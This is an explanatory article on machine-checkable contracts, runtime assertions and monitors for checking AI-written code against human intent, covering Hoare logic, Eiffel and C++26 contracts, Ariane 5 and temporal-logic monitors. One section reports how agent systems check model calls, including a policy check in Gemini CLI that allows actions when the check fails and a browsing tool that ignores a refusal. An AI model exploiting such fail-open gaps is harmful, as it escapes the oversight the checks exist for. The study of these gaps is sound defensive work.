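# Machine-checkable contracts and runtime assertions for checking AI-written software against human intent

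## What does it mean to check a program against what a person intended?

Checking software means comparing what a program does with a statement of what it should do. A machine-checkable contract is a statement of this kind that is precise enough for a computer to decide whether the program has followed it. One way to enforce a contract is with a runtime assertion, a true-or-false condition that a programmer places in the code and the computer evaluates whenever execution reaches it. Both ideas are decades old, but they matter more now because AI systems write so much new code. Google's *Cloud Next ‘26* (2026) reports that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn.

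Suppose someone asks an AI system for a function that removes duplicates from a list. Given [1,2,3,2,4], the function might keep one copy of each number and return [1,2,3,4], or drop every number that occurs more than once and return [1,3,4]. Both are fair readings of the request, but the programmer wanted [1,3,4]. The example comes from HumanEval, a popular set of Python programming problems. *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2024) points out that the written description doesn't specify which one is meant.

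A language model will typically answer with one line of Python, `list(dict.fromkeys(numbers))`, which keeps one copy of each number. The line runs and looks right, but it is wrong for this programmer. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) calls the difference between what a user means and what a program does the intent gap. A human developer narrows it by asking questions or knowing the project. AI agents can ask questions too, but according to *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026), they struggle to recognise that information is missing, even when asking would improve their solution.

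### Writing the intention down

Lahiri's remedy is to state two conditions the answer must meet. In the code below, `numbers` is the input list and `result` is the list the function returns.

```python
assert all(numbers.count(x) == 1 for x in result)
```

Every element of the result must occur exactly once in the input. The answer [1,2,3,4] fails, because 2 occurs twice in the input, and [1,3,4] passes. Unfortunately the empty list passes as well, since it has no elements that could break the rule. A further line closes that hole by requiring every number that occurs exactly once in the input to turn up in the result:

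```python
assert all(x in result for x in numbers if numbers.count(x) == 1)
```

Together the two lines rule out the keep-one-copy reading, though they leave some things open, such as the order of the result.

They are an example of a specification, a precise statement of required behaviour. Specifically, they form a postcondition, which is a condition on the result and the program's state that must be true when a function returns. A precondition is a condition on the inputs and state that must be true before the call, such as `numbers` being a list of integers. If a caller passes in something else, the function doesn't have to satisfy the postcondition.

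An oracle is whatever decides whether an observed output is correct. The assertions are an oracle written in code. Without them, the person who made the request is the oracle and has to notice that the output [1,2,3,4] still contains a 2.

In 1969 the computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, joined preconditions and postconditions in a single notation. Its modern form, the Hoare triple, is

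`{P} C {Q}`

where P is the precondition, C the program and Q the postcondition. (Hoare's own layout was P{Q}R, with the program in the middle.) In words: if P is true when C starts, and C finishes, then Q is true at the end. For the duplicate-removal function, P is "`numbers` is a list of integers", C is the call `result = remove_duplicates(numbers)`, and Q is the pair of assertions.

The words "and C finishes" limit the triple to runs that end. Hoare's worked example divides x by y, both nonnegative integers, by repeated subtraction. The program sets a remainder r to x and a quotient q to 0. While y ≤ r, it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. Hoare proves that at the end r is smaller than y and x = r + y × q. The proof uses an invariant, a condition that stays true at set points, in this case on each pass of the loop. When the program divides 7 by 2, the pair (r, q) goes through (7, 0),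 (5, 1), (3, 2) and (1, 3), and r + 2q equals 7 every time. If y is 0, subtracting it changes nothing, so the loop never ends, but the triple is still true. Showing that a program finishes takes a separate proof.

Invariants are useful outside loops too. A programmer might require that an account's balance equal the sum of its recorded transactions whenever no operation on the account is in progress.

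### Meeting the specification and meaning the right thing

A Hoare triple relates code to a specification, but it does not show that either matches what a person intended. Hoare wrote that a program's most important property is whether it accomplishes its user's intentions, and that his method could establish this only if someone could describe those intentions rigorously.

Engineers divide the problem into verification, which checks whether the code meets the specification, and validation, which checks whether the specification matches what the person meant. GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* credits the software engineer Barry Boehm with expressing verification in 1984 as the question "am I building the product right?" and validation as "am I building the right product?"

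Programs that pass verification but fail validation are easy to construct. If the request is for a sorting function but the specification requires only that the output be in order, *claimcheck* (2026) observes that a program that ignores its input and returns an empty list provably meets the specification. An overly narrow precondition causes a similar problem, which *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) raises as a risk for agents that write their own specifications. If the precondition of `remove_duplicates` required a list without repeats, a function that returned its input unchanged would satisfy both of Lahiri's assertions.

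Such errors also occur in serious software. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote in SPARK, a version of the Ada programming language designed for proof. One component implemented FrodoKEM, a scheme for exchanging encryption keys. Its encoding routine always packed two bits of the message into each coefficient, which is correct only for the smallest of the scheme's parameter sets. The prover confirmed that the code was free of run-time errors, and the code passed its test vectors (inputs with known correct outputs) for the smallest set. Only test vectors for the larger sets exposed the defect.

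FrodoKEM has a published standard against which a person can compare the specification, but most software requests have no such standard. Lahiri argues that the user is the only oracle for a specification. That seems right for a request like "remove duplicates", because nobody else knows which list the user wanted. A person therefore has to judge whether the specification is right. An intent contract is a specification that a machine can check and that a person has approved as stating what they want. Lahiri's two assertions become an intent contract only when the person who asked for the function has read and approved them.

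### From a single test to a whole language

Specifications differ in how much behaviour they pin down, and Lahiri arranges them along a range from partial to complete.

The smallest check is a test, which pairs one input with its expected output. For example, a test might say that `remove_duplicates([1,2,3,2,4])` should return `[1,3,4]`. This rules out the reading in which the function keeps one copy of each repeated number. A person can judge the example in seconds, but it doesn't cover any other list.

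Executable contracts, which Lahiri calls code contracts, are assertions, preconditions, postconditions and invariants written in an ordinary programming language. Lahiri's two lines are executable contracts that apply to every list of numbers, and a programmer can write their equivalent in Java, C++ or Rust without special tools.

Logical contracts need a language built for proof, such as Dafny, F\* or Verus. These languages let a programmer state conditions over infinitely many values, or use "ghost" variables that exist only for the proof and are absent from the running program. In Dafny, where a postcondition goes by the name of an ensures clause, the duplicate-removal contract fits on one line:

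```dafny
ensures forall x :: x in result <==> multiset(numbers)[x] == 1
```

For every integer x, the result contains x exactly when the input contains one copy of it. No computer can test every integer, so a verifier (a tool that tries to prove code meets its contract) has to reason about all of them at once.

Domain-specific languages, which are small notations for a single kind of job, are at the far end. Their specifications are complete enough for a tool to generate the program from them. Lahiri's example is 3DGen, in which AI agents translate the prose of internet standards into a notation called 3D, and a compiler turns each description into a parser, the code that reads incoming data. 3DGen has produced verified parsers for 20 network formats. Generating the code this way largely settles verification, so the main remaining task is validation, which means checking whether the 3D description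 matches the standard.

A more complete specification can still misstate what the person intended. A complete Dafny contract for the wrong reading is wrong about every list with a repeated element, whereas a test that wrongly expects [1,2,3,4] is wrong about only one list. Lahiri advises starting with tests where a request is ambiguous, meaning where different models would write code that behaves differently, and adding fuller contracts where reliability matters more.

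### Chosen inputs, real executions, all inputs

How to write a specification and how to check it are separate decisions, although they constrain each other. For example, the duplicate-removal postcondition can be used in a test, a live system or a proof, and each use provides different evidence.

In testing, a person or a tool picks some inputs, runs the function and checks whether each result satisfies the postcondition. This takes little effort, but it finds only the bugs that the chosen inputs trigger. The model's one-line function returns [1,2,3] when given [1,2,3], so it passes. It would also pass a thousand more tests if none of the lists contained a repeat.

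A runtime check leaves the assertions in the finished program, so they run on every call, with whatever data users supply. The one-line function now fails on the first list with a repeated number, even if nobody tested such a list. But the failure appears only when the program receives such a list, possibly while a customer is using it, and the checks slow the program down. Lahiri's assertions rescan the whole input for each number they examine. On a list of 100,000 different numbers, each assertion makes at least ten billion comparisons, while the one-line function makes a single pass.

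A proof covers every input that the precondition allows, before the program runs at all. The claim to be proved is the Hoare triple, spelled out over program states:

`for all s, t: if P(s) and C can run from s and finish in t, then Q(s, t)`

Here s is the state at the start and t is the state at the end. The postcondition has to mention both because "exactly once in the input" refers to the list as it was before the function ran. The model's one-line function cannot be proved correct because [1,2,3,2,4] is a counterexample. Proof requires richer specifications and more sophisticated tools than testing, and it depends on its own assumptions.

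### Why a plan in prose guides an agent but cannot check it

Many developers who work with AI agents already write down what they want, mostly in prose, before any code exists. In spec-driven development, a developer and an agent draft a requirements document, and the agent then works from it. In *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) collected 470,795 such files from 73,030 public repositories. Nearly all of the files were first committed in 2025 or later. GitHub's Spec Kit toolkit goes from specification to plan to task list to implementation, and each phase produces a text file that gives the agent context for the next.

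These files seem to help. Most of the 21 practitioners whom Agarwal and colleagues interviewed found that specifications made their agents more reliable, although they could not separate this benefit from improvements in the models over the same months.

But a mechanical check needs a condition that is either true or false for a given output. Whether [1,3,4] satisfies "Remove duplicates from the list" is unclear until somebody decides what the instruction means, and with a prose file the agent decides as it reads. Small differences in wording can affect its decision. One practitioner quoted in *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* works on a team that writes "must" in its instructions because an agent may take "should" as optional. GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI* (2025) describes specifications as "living, executable artifacts", but they are executable only in the sense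 that an agent acts on them, and Lahiri calls them "uncheckable".

Some requirements written in prose are easy to turn into checks. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) gives the example of a refund that a payment system must execute exactly once, however often the request is retried with the same key. A test can send the request twice and look for a single entry in the ledger. The same paper calls a constraint that no tool can enforce "a wish". Amazon's coding tool Kiro partly automates the conversion from prose to checks by extracting testable properties from requirements that follow a fixed sentence pattern. Kiro's developers warn that a property that is too weak or states the wrong invariant will pass even when the program's real behaviour is wrong. A second model can also compare the prose with the code, but its verdict then depends on how it interprets the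 prose.

A program is always checked against a translation of the prose, and it matters who made the translation. Nearly all the practitioners Agarwal and colleagues interviewed verified code mainly through tests that agents had written. Most of those who used the tools but hadn't built one read only part of the specifications or delegated the review to other agents. Suppose an agent takes "remove duplicates" to mean keeping one copy of each value. It writes a function that returns [1,2,3,4] and then a test that expects [1,2,3,4]. The test passes, but no one has compared the result with what the person wanted.

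### More code, fewer readers

People misunderstood requirements long before language models existed, but Lahiri argues that AI makes the problem worse for two reasons. It produces code faster than people can review it, and the code is plausible by construction, meaning it compiles, looks right and often passes a few tests, so its errors are harder to spot than those in hand-written code. Lahiri doesn't measure the effect of plausibility, but there is now solid data on review.

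*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026, AI wrote about 90% of pull requests, the sets of changes submitted for inclusion in a codebase. The number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold since early 2025, while the number of reviewers had grown 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. AI reviewers took over much of this work.

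The rates at which the company's developers reverted changes and made later fixes stayed flat. That is mildly reassuring, but both measures count only faults that somebody noticed, and a function that keeps one copy too many may go unnoticed for a long time. The evidence also comes from a single, unusually enthusiastic company.

In public GitHub projects, by contrast, review of agents' code has become more common. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that the share of agents' pull requests merged without review fell from over 50% to roughly 12% by February 2026, close to the rate for human authors. Declining review is therefore not inevitable, but keeping it up takes work. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, measured this across about 700 firms. Coding agents raised the number of lines written by 30%, but reviews took longer, more changes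 needed revision, and the firms did not complete significantly more tasks or projects.

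## How do contracts and assertions check a program while it runs?

In 1986 Bertrand Meyer began publishing a method called design by contract and Eiffel, a programming language built around it. Hoare had used preconditions and postconditions to prove things about programs. Meyer put them in the program text, where the computer could evaluate them on every call. He also added a rule about responsibility, modelled on a business contract.

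Under this rule, the calling code must make the precondition true before it calls a function and can then rely on the postcondition. The function can rely on the precondition and must make the postcondition true by the time it returns. A failed precondition therefore points to a bug in the calling code, and a failed postcondition to a bug in the function.

Here is an Eiffel function that withdraws money from an account:

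```eiffel
withdraw (amount: INTEGER)
    require
        amount > 0 and amount <= balance
    do
        balance := balance - amount
        if amount > 100 then
            balance := balance - 2
        end
    ensure
        balance = old balance - amount
    end
```

The precondition follows `require`, the postcondition follows `ensure`, and the function's body goes between them. Suppose a bank asked for withdrawals with no charge, but the AI system that wrote the function added a charge of 2 on amounts over 100. The account holds 300.

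The call `withdraw(500)` breaks the precondition because 500 is more than the balance. Eiffel raises an exception, a signal that interrupts normal execution, before the function body runs. The bug is in the calling code, which should have compared the amount with the balance first.

The call `withdraw(200)` satisfies the precondition. The function subtracts 200 and then another 2, which leaves 98, but the postcondition requires 300 − 200 = 100. This time the bug is in `withdraw`. (If the bank does charge for large withdrawals, the bug is in the contract, and the computer can't tell the difference.)

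Because the caller is responsible for the precondition, the body of `withdraw` doesn't need to test the amount again. But a precondition does not replace checks on data from outside the program. A customer who types 500 at a cash machine has not exposed a bug, so the program should respond with an ordinary `if` and a polite message. In *Contracts for C++*, the design that C++ has adopted, Berne, Doumler and Krzemieński (2025) advise against using contracts for input validation. Teams often switch contract checks off in the finished program, which would also remove the validation.

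### Old values and invariants

In the postcondition, `old balance` means the balance before the function ran. Eiffel stores this value, 300, when the call begins. After the body finishes, Eiffel compares the current balance with the stored value minus the amount.

A number is easy to store, but a list can cause trouble. A program may store only a reference to the list, meaning its location in memory, and then any later change to the list also changes the "old" value. Lahiri's two assertions for removing duplicates have a similar weakness, as this function shows:

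```python
def remove_duplicates(numbers):
    numbers[:] = dict.fromkeys(numbers)
    return numbers
```

The function overwrites its input with one copy of each value, so [1,2,3,2,4] becomes [1,2,3,4], and returns that same list. The programmer didn't want this interpretation. Both assertions still pass if they run afterwards, because they count occurrences in the altered list, where every number occurs exactly once. To prevent this, the program has to copy the input at the start, with `old_numbers = list(numbers)`, and count occurrences in the copy. Copying takes time and memory on every call.

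A withdrawal has to change both an account's balance and its record of transactions, so the invariant that the two must agree is false between those steps. Eiffel therefore checks the invariant only after the program creates the account and at the start and end of each call from outside the account. It doesn't check when one of the account's own functions calls another. If the invariant fails at the end of a call, the function that just ran is probably at fault. If it fails at the start, something changed the account's data between calls, perhaps another part of the program that shares the list of transactions.

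### Contracts in Java, Ada, Python and C++

Other languages adopted Eiffel's contracts, although Eiffel itself never became mainstream. The Java Modeling Language (JML) puts contracts in specially marked comments, which an ordinary Java compiler ignores and a separate tool turns into runtime checks. In JML, `\old(balance)` means the balance before the call. Since Ada 2012, programmers have been able to attach `Pre` and `Post` conditions to a function in Ada, where the same value is written `Balance'Old`. SPARK uses the same notation for proof, so a team can run a contract during testing and later try to prove it.

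Python has only the plain `assert` statement, but libraries such as icontract and deal let a programmer attach preconditions and postconditions to a function. icontract's `snapshot` feature copies the values a programmer specifies before the function runs, so that postconditions can refer to the old values. Starting Python with `-O` removes all `assert` statements and, by default, disables icontract's checks.

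C++ is the latest large language to add contracts, in its C++26 standard. Berne and colleagues illustrate the three kinds of check with a toy function:

```cpp
int f(const int x)
    pre (x != 1)
    post (r : r == x && r != 2)
{
    contract_assert (x != 3);
    return x;
}
```

The name `r` stands for the result. The call `f(1)` breaks the precondition, `f(2)` breaks the postcondition, `f(3)` breaks the assertion in the body, and `f(0)` and `f(4)` pass. The design has no equivalent of `old`, although its developers expect someone to propose one later. For now, to check the contract for `withdraw`, a C++ programmer has to save the old balance and compare it with the new one in a `contract_assert` at the end of the body.

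Each check runs in one of four modes, which determines what happens if its condition is false. Two of the modes call a handler, a function that receives details such as where the failed condition is in the code. A team can write its own handler.

| Mode | Evaluates the condition | Calls the handler | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ignore | no | no | nothing detects it |
| observe | yes | yes | the program continues |
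| enforce | yes | yes | the program stops |
| quick-enforce | yes | no | the program stops at once |

Developers set the mode outside the contract, usually when they compile the program, so the same contract violation can stop the program in one build and do nothing in another. Someone who finds good contracts in AI-written C++ still has to find out whether the checks are on.

Contracts divided the C++ committee. *Are C++ Contracts Ready to Ship in C++26?*, a paper for the committee, suggested that the design might need more time and pointed to Concepts, an earlier feature that the committee removed from C++11 and reintroduced, refined, in C++20. Sutter (2026), in *C++26 is done!*, reports that the committee approved the whole standard by 114 votes to 12 with 3 abstentions, and that disagreement about contracts was the main reason for the votes against. According to Sutter (2026), in *Trip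 report*, the committee has already extended contracts in the draft of C++29 to allow preconditions and postconditions on virtual functions, which a more specialised class can replace with its own versions. A replacement should accept every call that the original accepts and guarantee at least as much about the result.

### What should happen after a failure?

Berne and colleagues distinguish a contract violation from an error such as a missing file. A program can often recover from an error, but a violation usually means that the code has a bug only a programmer can fix. This is a reason to stop the program, since it may corrupt its data if it keeps running with a known bug.

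However, stopping the program is not always the safest choice, because a new contract may itself be wrong, and enforcing it would then crash a working program. A community guide, wrocpp's *contracts 2026*, recommends the observe mode for adding contracts to existing code, so that violations appear in the logs before they can stop the program. It suggests enforce for live systems and quick-enforce for systems with strict time limits.

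As a compromise, Eiffel lets a function have a `rescue` section, which runs after an exception, repairs the object, and then either tries again or reports the failure to the caller. In the example, `withdraw(200)` has already reduced the balance to 98 when the postcondition fails. The rescue section should restore the balance to 300 before reporting the failure, or the customer will lose 202 on a failed withdrawal.

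The right response to a failed check also depends on where the program runs. A web server can abandon one customer's request and continue to serve the others, but the control system of a rocket in flight has no similar option.

### What the checks cost

Many checks take almost no time to run, such as the precondition of `withdraw`, which makes two comparisons. C++26 also includes a "hardened" standard library, which checks, for example, that a program doesn't read past the end of a list. Apple and Google already use these checks across hundreds of millions of lines of code, and Sutter puts the average slowdown at 0.3%. At Google, they have led to fixes for over 1,000 bugs and reduced the rate of segmentation faults, a common kind of crash, by 30%.

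The two assertions for removing duplicates take far longer to run. On a list of 100,000 different numbers, each makes 10¹⁰ comparisons to count occurrences. The second also searches the result for each number, scanning half the list on average, which adds 5 × 10⁹ comparisons. At 100 million comparisons a second, the total of 2.5 × 10¹⁰ would take over four minutes, while the function itself needs a fraction of a second.

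A better version counts once:

```python
from collections import Counter
counts = Counter(old_numbers)
assert set(result) == {x for x in counts if counts[x] == 1}
```

`Counter` goes through the input once and counts how often each number occurs. The last line checks that the numbers in the result are exactly those that occur once, which is what the two assertions checked together. Building and comparing the two sets takes about three more passes, so the check needs roughly 400,000 steps instead of 25 billion. Its running time grows in proportion to the length of the list, but it needs extra memory for the counts.

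Some conditions are slow to check no matter how the check is written. Binary search finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the part it has to search, so a list of a million items takes about 20 comparisons. Confirming its precondition, that the list is sorted, takes 999,999. Running that check on every call would cancel the time binary search saves, so a team can instead run it during testing or on a small sample of live calls.

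### What a runtime check misses

A runtime check covers only the executions that occur. The unwanted charge in `withdraw` applies to amounts over 100, so a thousand withdrawals of 50 will all satisfy the postcondition.

If `withdraw` also controls a cash machine and pays out the notes before it returns, a failed postcondition reports the mistake after the money has gone. It is safer to use one function to plan an irreversible action and a second, with a precondition that checks the plan, to carry it out.

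A check can also change the behavior of the program it is checking. The Python line `assert tasks.pop() == "start"` removes the last item from a list to compare it with `"start"`. If a team tests with assertions on and then runs the program with Python's `-O` option, which removes them, the item stays in the list and the program behaves differently. JML therefore lets contracts call only functions that its users have marked as free of side effects. C++26 treats variables inside a condition as read-only by default. It also lets compilers skip a condition's side effects or evaluate the condition more than once, so programmers can't depend on those side effects.

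Finally, a computer can't execute some conditions as written. The Dafny contract for removing duplicates begins with `forall x`, which covers every integer, but a runtime check needs to look only at numbers in the input or the result, because any other number satisfies the condition automatically. There is no such shortcut for a rule that a function must give an answer for every possible piece of text. Berne and colleagues give another example, a precondition that a function passed in as an argument will return if called. A check that calls the function to find out might never finish. Rules about the order of events need a monitor that keeps a history, because an assertion has access only to the current state and whatever the program has saved.

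### The argument over Ariane 5

The most famous dispute about contracts concerns the first Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up about 40 seconds into its flight on 4 June 1996. The fault was in its inertial reference system, which tracks the rocket's position and movement and used software from the older Ariane 4. One routine converted the horizontal bias from a 64-bit floating-point value to a 16-bit integer, which can't hold anything above 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times faster than Ariane 4, and the value grew too large. The conversion raised an exception and the unit shut down. Its backup, which ran the same software, had just failed in the same way. The calculation wasn't needed in flight, because its purpose was to align the unit before lift-off.

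The engineers had identified seven variables that might overflow and protected four of them. They left the other three, including the horizontal bias, unprotected because they wanted to keep the computer's workload below 80% and their analysis indicated, correctly for Ariane 4, that these values would stay within range.

Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, called the accident a "reuse specification error": the code depended on a limit that it did not state. They proposed this precondition:

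```eiffel
convert (horizontal_bias: INTEGER): INTEGER
    require
        horizontal_bias <= Maximum_bias
```

They thought a contract would probably have saved the rocket, for three reasons. The check might have failed during testing. It could also have stayed on during the flight, though they conceded that the limits on computing time would probably have ruled this out. Most importantly, they expected quality reviewers to compare every call with the written precondition and notice that Ariane 5 would break it. They concluded that reuse without a contract is "sheer folly".

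Ken Garlington, who developed flight-control software at Lockheed Martin, disputed each step. His *Critique of "Put it in the contract"* (1997) begins with the precondition. It takes an integer, but the software failed while converting a floating-point number to an integer, so it would have failed before reaching the check. The precondition also has no lower limit, so a large negative number would pass and then overflow. This seems to me the most instructive part of the exchange, because two experts who knew which fault they wanted to catch wrote a contract that would have missed it.

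Even a correct precondition would not have been enough by itself. The engineers would have had to write down a limit they believed the value could never reach. Reviewers would have had to pick it out from thousands of potential problems and compare it with Ariane 5's trajectory, which the project's partners had agreed to leave out of the unit's specification. Tests with Ariane 4's flight data would have satisfied the precondition. The main contractor had decided not to test the unit within the whole rocket system. With the right trajectory, that test would have exposed the fault without any contract, and simulations after the accident did reproduce it.

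Leaving the check on in flight would not have helped either, because the software had already detected the problem. When Meyer asked on an internet forum where the missing assertion had been, Eachus (1997), in *Re: Papers on the Ariane-5 crash and Design by Contract*, replied, "In lots of places, including the code." The designers had assumed that out-of-range data meant broken hardware, so the specified response was to shut the unit down and let the backup take over. That works for a random hardware fault, but not for a bug that both units share. Garlington (1997), in *LONG DRAFT*, an early version of the critique, noted that Jézéquel and Meyer had not discussed how the software should react to a violation. The official inquiry suggested that the unit could have kept supplying its best estimates.

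The draft also warned about switching checks off after testing. Removing them changes a program's timing, which can hide or expose faults in a system that has to respond within fixed time limits. Garlington had also documented Ada compilers that generated correct code with checks on and incorrect code with them off.

Jézéquel later replied that the original paper was "much less ambitious" than Garlington had taken it to be. Garlington has the better case on whether the proposed check would have saved the rocket. But the inquiry, in a passage Garlington quotes, supports a weaker version of the argument for contracts. It found that a statement of the unit's operating limits would have helped reveal the mismatch with Ariane 5's trajectory, and that such a statement "should be mandatory for every mission-critical device". The statement can only help if it reaches someone who also has the trajectory.

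### Can language models write useful assertions?

AI systems that write code could also write its assertions. In *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications*, Le-Anh, Le and Nguyen (2026) tested how well models insert assertions in the middle of a program, where a check can show which step went wrong. Programming contest entrants wrote the programs, so the results apply only indirectly to AI-written code.

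In one of their examples, a program merges overlapping intervals. It should first sort the intervals by their starting points, but a bug makes it sort by end points. Given [10,20] and [1,100], it returns [10,100] instead of [1,100]. If an assertion after the sort requires the starting points to be in order, it fails before the merging begins. A weak assertion in the same place, such as one that requires the list's length to be at least zero, can never fail because it is always true.

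The researchers used three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model family. To create training data, they took human-written solutions that passed more than 30 tests and made mutants, which are copies with one line changed. A "teacher" model then proposed assertions, ran them and revised them. The researchers kept an annotated program only if its assertions always held on the correct version and each assertion they could test against mutants rejected at least 90% of them. They trained the models on the results and evaluated them on 150 other contest problems. The table shows each model's scores before and after training.

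| Model size (parameters) | Assertions hold on correct runs | Mutants rejected | Accuracy at judging programs | Bugs repaired at first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 28% → 44% | 17% → 78% | 60.0% → 65.3% | 8.9% → 14.0% |
| 14 billion | 52% → 65% | 20% → 77% | 63.3% → 68.0% | 23.7% → 24.1% |
| 32 billion | 63% → 81% | 26% → 68% | 69.3% → 73.3% | 26.1% → 28.3% |

The "accuracy" column averages a model's success on correct programs and on faulty ones, so guessing would score 50%. In the last two columns, the trained models also received evidence from running their assertions, so the results don't show how much of the benefit came from training and how much from that evidence.

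The largest model learned to write assertions that caught most mutants, but using them made it only slightly better at judging or repairing programs. With the assertions, it accepted about half as many faulty programs as before but rejected slightly more correct ones. Another method, which reasons about program states in ordinary English, did almost as well, at 72.7%, but processed about 45 times as much text. Even the best model's assertions sometimes failed on correct runs, so a team that deployed them directly to a live system in enforce mode would risk crashing working software.

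### When the function is a language model

Many programs now call a language model where they would once have called a function, for example to choose the next tool or decide whether an action is allowed. Meyer's division of responsibility normally lets a caller rely on a function's postcondition, but nobody can code a model's reply in advance, so the program has to check every reply itself. The checks also have to stay on after testing, since the model may answer differently next time.

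Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, examined 496 places where 40 popular open-source agent systems, including Codex and Gemini CLI, call a model. They sorted the conditions around each call into three levels of assurance. Suppose a model may use only certain tools:

- A *prompt-only* condition asks the model to stay within the list, and nothing verifies that it did.
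- A *code-checked* condition compares the model's choice with the list and rejects or repairs anything else.
- A *capability-bound* condition gives that part of the program no access to other tools, so the model can't break the rule.

The researchers used four AI agents to find missing checks. The first described the purpose of each call, and the second used that description, without seeing the code, to derive the conditions the call required. The third extracted the conditions that the code enforced, and the fourth compared the two sets. Human reviewers made 17,428 judgments on the agents' work.

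Only 5.3% of the programs' calls satisfied their whole contract, and 63% of the conditions that the calls needed were missing, incomplete or otherwise inadequate. This was true even though 82% of the calls had code checks both before and after, and the programs enforced 78% of their existing conditions in code or by limiting capabilities. Programs often checked that a reply had the right format without checking that its content was acceptable. They also left 268 simple conditions, such as limits on the length of a list, entirely to the prompt.

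Some of the worst gaps were in how the software handled failed checks. Gemini CLI has an optional safety feature that uses a model to check whether an action complies with a policy. The code allows the action if the request fails or the reply is empty or unreadable. In Skyvern, which automates web browsing, the policy check correctly refused a click, but the code that performed the click never read the refusal.

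The 5.3% figure overstates the problem, because a call fails the test if a single condition is incomplete, and other analysts might have listed fewer conditions. The researchers found no security consequence for most of the gaps. In 114 of them, a missing condition contributed to a feasible attack or harmful error. The researchers grouped these into 60 underlying faults and triggered 38 of the faults in practice. Adding the missing condition in code stopped the original exploit in all 38 cases and completely fixed 23 of the faults. Several of the others were only partly fixed because deciding whether a reply was acceptable required understanding its meaning, which a simple coded rule could not do.

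## How can a monitor check behaviour over time, and what can it not check?

A postcondition covers a single call, but many requirements concern the order of several calls. For example, after a password reset, a website must not accept any request from a session (the period during which a browser stays logged in) that began before the reset. Otherwise, a thief who logged in with the old password could keep using the account. Whether the site may accept a request therefore depends on when the session began and whether the password has been reset since.

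Runtime verification checks such rules on a running program. A programmer or a tool first instruments the program by adding code that reports each relevant event, such as a reset. The recorded sequence of events is called a trace. A runtime monitor reads the trace one event at a time and raises an alarm when an event breaks the rule.

### From a rule to a machine

Linear temporal logic, or LTL, extends ordinary true-or-false logic with operators for time. The password rule needs only one of them, `G`, which means "always, from now on". For a single session, starting when it opens, the rule is

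`G (reset → G ¬accept)`

The formula means that whenever a reset happens, the site never again accepts a request from this session. The arrow means "if ... then" and `¬` means "not".

A tool can translate this formula into a finite-state machine, which has a fixed set of states and moves between them as events arrive. The machine here has three states. It starts in *current*, a reset moves it to *revoked*, and an accepted request then moves it to *violated*, where it stays. In Python:

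```python
NEXT = {("current", "reset"): "revoked",
        ("revoked", "accept"): "violated"}

def step(state, event):
    return NEXT.get((state, event), state)
```

If the table has no entry for an event, the state stays the same. Suppose a thief opens session A with a stolen password, and the owner then resets the password and opens session B:

| | Event | Machine for A | Machine for B |
|---|---|---|---|
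| 1 | session A opens | current | |
| 2 | site accepts a request from A | current | |
| 3 | owner resets the password | revoked | |
| 4 | session B opens | revoked | current |
| 5 | site accepts a request from B | revoked | current |
| 6 | site accepts a request from A | **violated** | current |

Event 6 breaks the rule. The monitor needs one machine per session because events 5 and 6 differ only in the session they come from. A single machine for the whole account would already be in *revoked* at event 5 and raise a false alarm about the owner. If that machine returned to *current* whenever a new session opened, it would miss the thief at event 6. The monitor therefore sends each accepted request to the machine for its session, and each reset to all the machines for that account.

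The same method finds bugs in ordinary software. *A Generic and Efficient Python Runtime Verification System and its Large-scale Evaluation* (Shen, Yaseen and colleagues, 2025) presents PyMOP, a monitoring tool for Python. One of its rules forbids a program from checking its permission to read a file and then opening the file, because an attacker can swap the file between the two steps. PyMOP found that mycli, a popular database tool, did this with a file of passwords, and mycli's developers accepted a fix. This rule needs a separate machine for each file. Otherwise, PyMOP would report a violation when a program checked one file and opened another.

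### Satisfied, violated or undecided

A monitor sees only the beginning of an execution that may go on indefinitely. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, therefore use three verdicts, which depend on how the trace could continue:

- *Violated*: no continuation satisfies the rule.
- *Satisfied*: every continuation satisfies the rule.
- *Undecided*: some continuations satisfy the rule and others break it.

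After event 6, the verdict for session A is "violated", and no later event can change it. The verdict for session B is "undecided", because a second reset could revoke the session and the site could then wrongly accept its next request. The password rule never reaches "satisfied", however long the site behaves correctly.

Other rules can produce all three verdicts. Bauer and colleagues give the example of a C++ program that must not start a thread (a task that runs alongside the rest of the program) until it has finished initialising. The verdict is undecided until one of these events happens. The program violates the rule if a thread starts first, but if initialisation finishes first, the rule is satisfied and the monitor can stop.

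To build a monitor, their tool constructs two automata, which are state machines that read infinite traces. One accepts the traces that satisfy the formula, and the other accepts those that violate it. For each state, the tool works out whether the automaton could still accept some infinite trace from there. The monitor runs both automata on the events as they arrive. The verdict is "violated" once the first automaton can no longer accept any continuation of the trace, and "satisfied" once the second can no longer do so. The monitor therefore gives its verdict at the earliest possible event.

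In theory, the number of states in a monitor can grow as fast as 2 to the power 2ⁿ for a formula of length n. This growth rarely matters in practice. For 54 formulas from real system designs, the monitors had roughly as many states as the formulas had symbols.

### Rules that no finite trace can settle

The website should also answer people who ask for a reset. "Every reset request is eventually answered" needs another operator, `F`, which means "now or at some later time":

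`G (request → F answer)`

Suppose a site must eventually answer every reset request. If a user has waited an hour for an answer, the site hasn't violated the rule, because it may still answer tomorrow. Even after it answers, it hasn't satisfied the rule, because it may ignore the next request. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) shows that a rule of this form stays undecided after every finite trace, so a monitor for it is useless.

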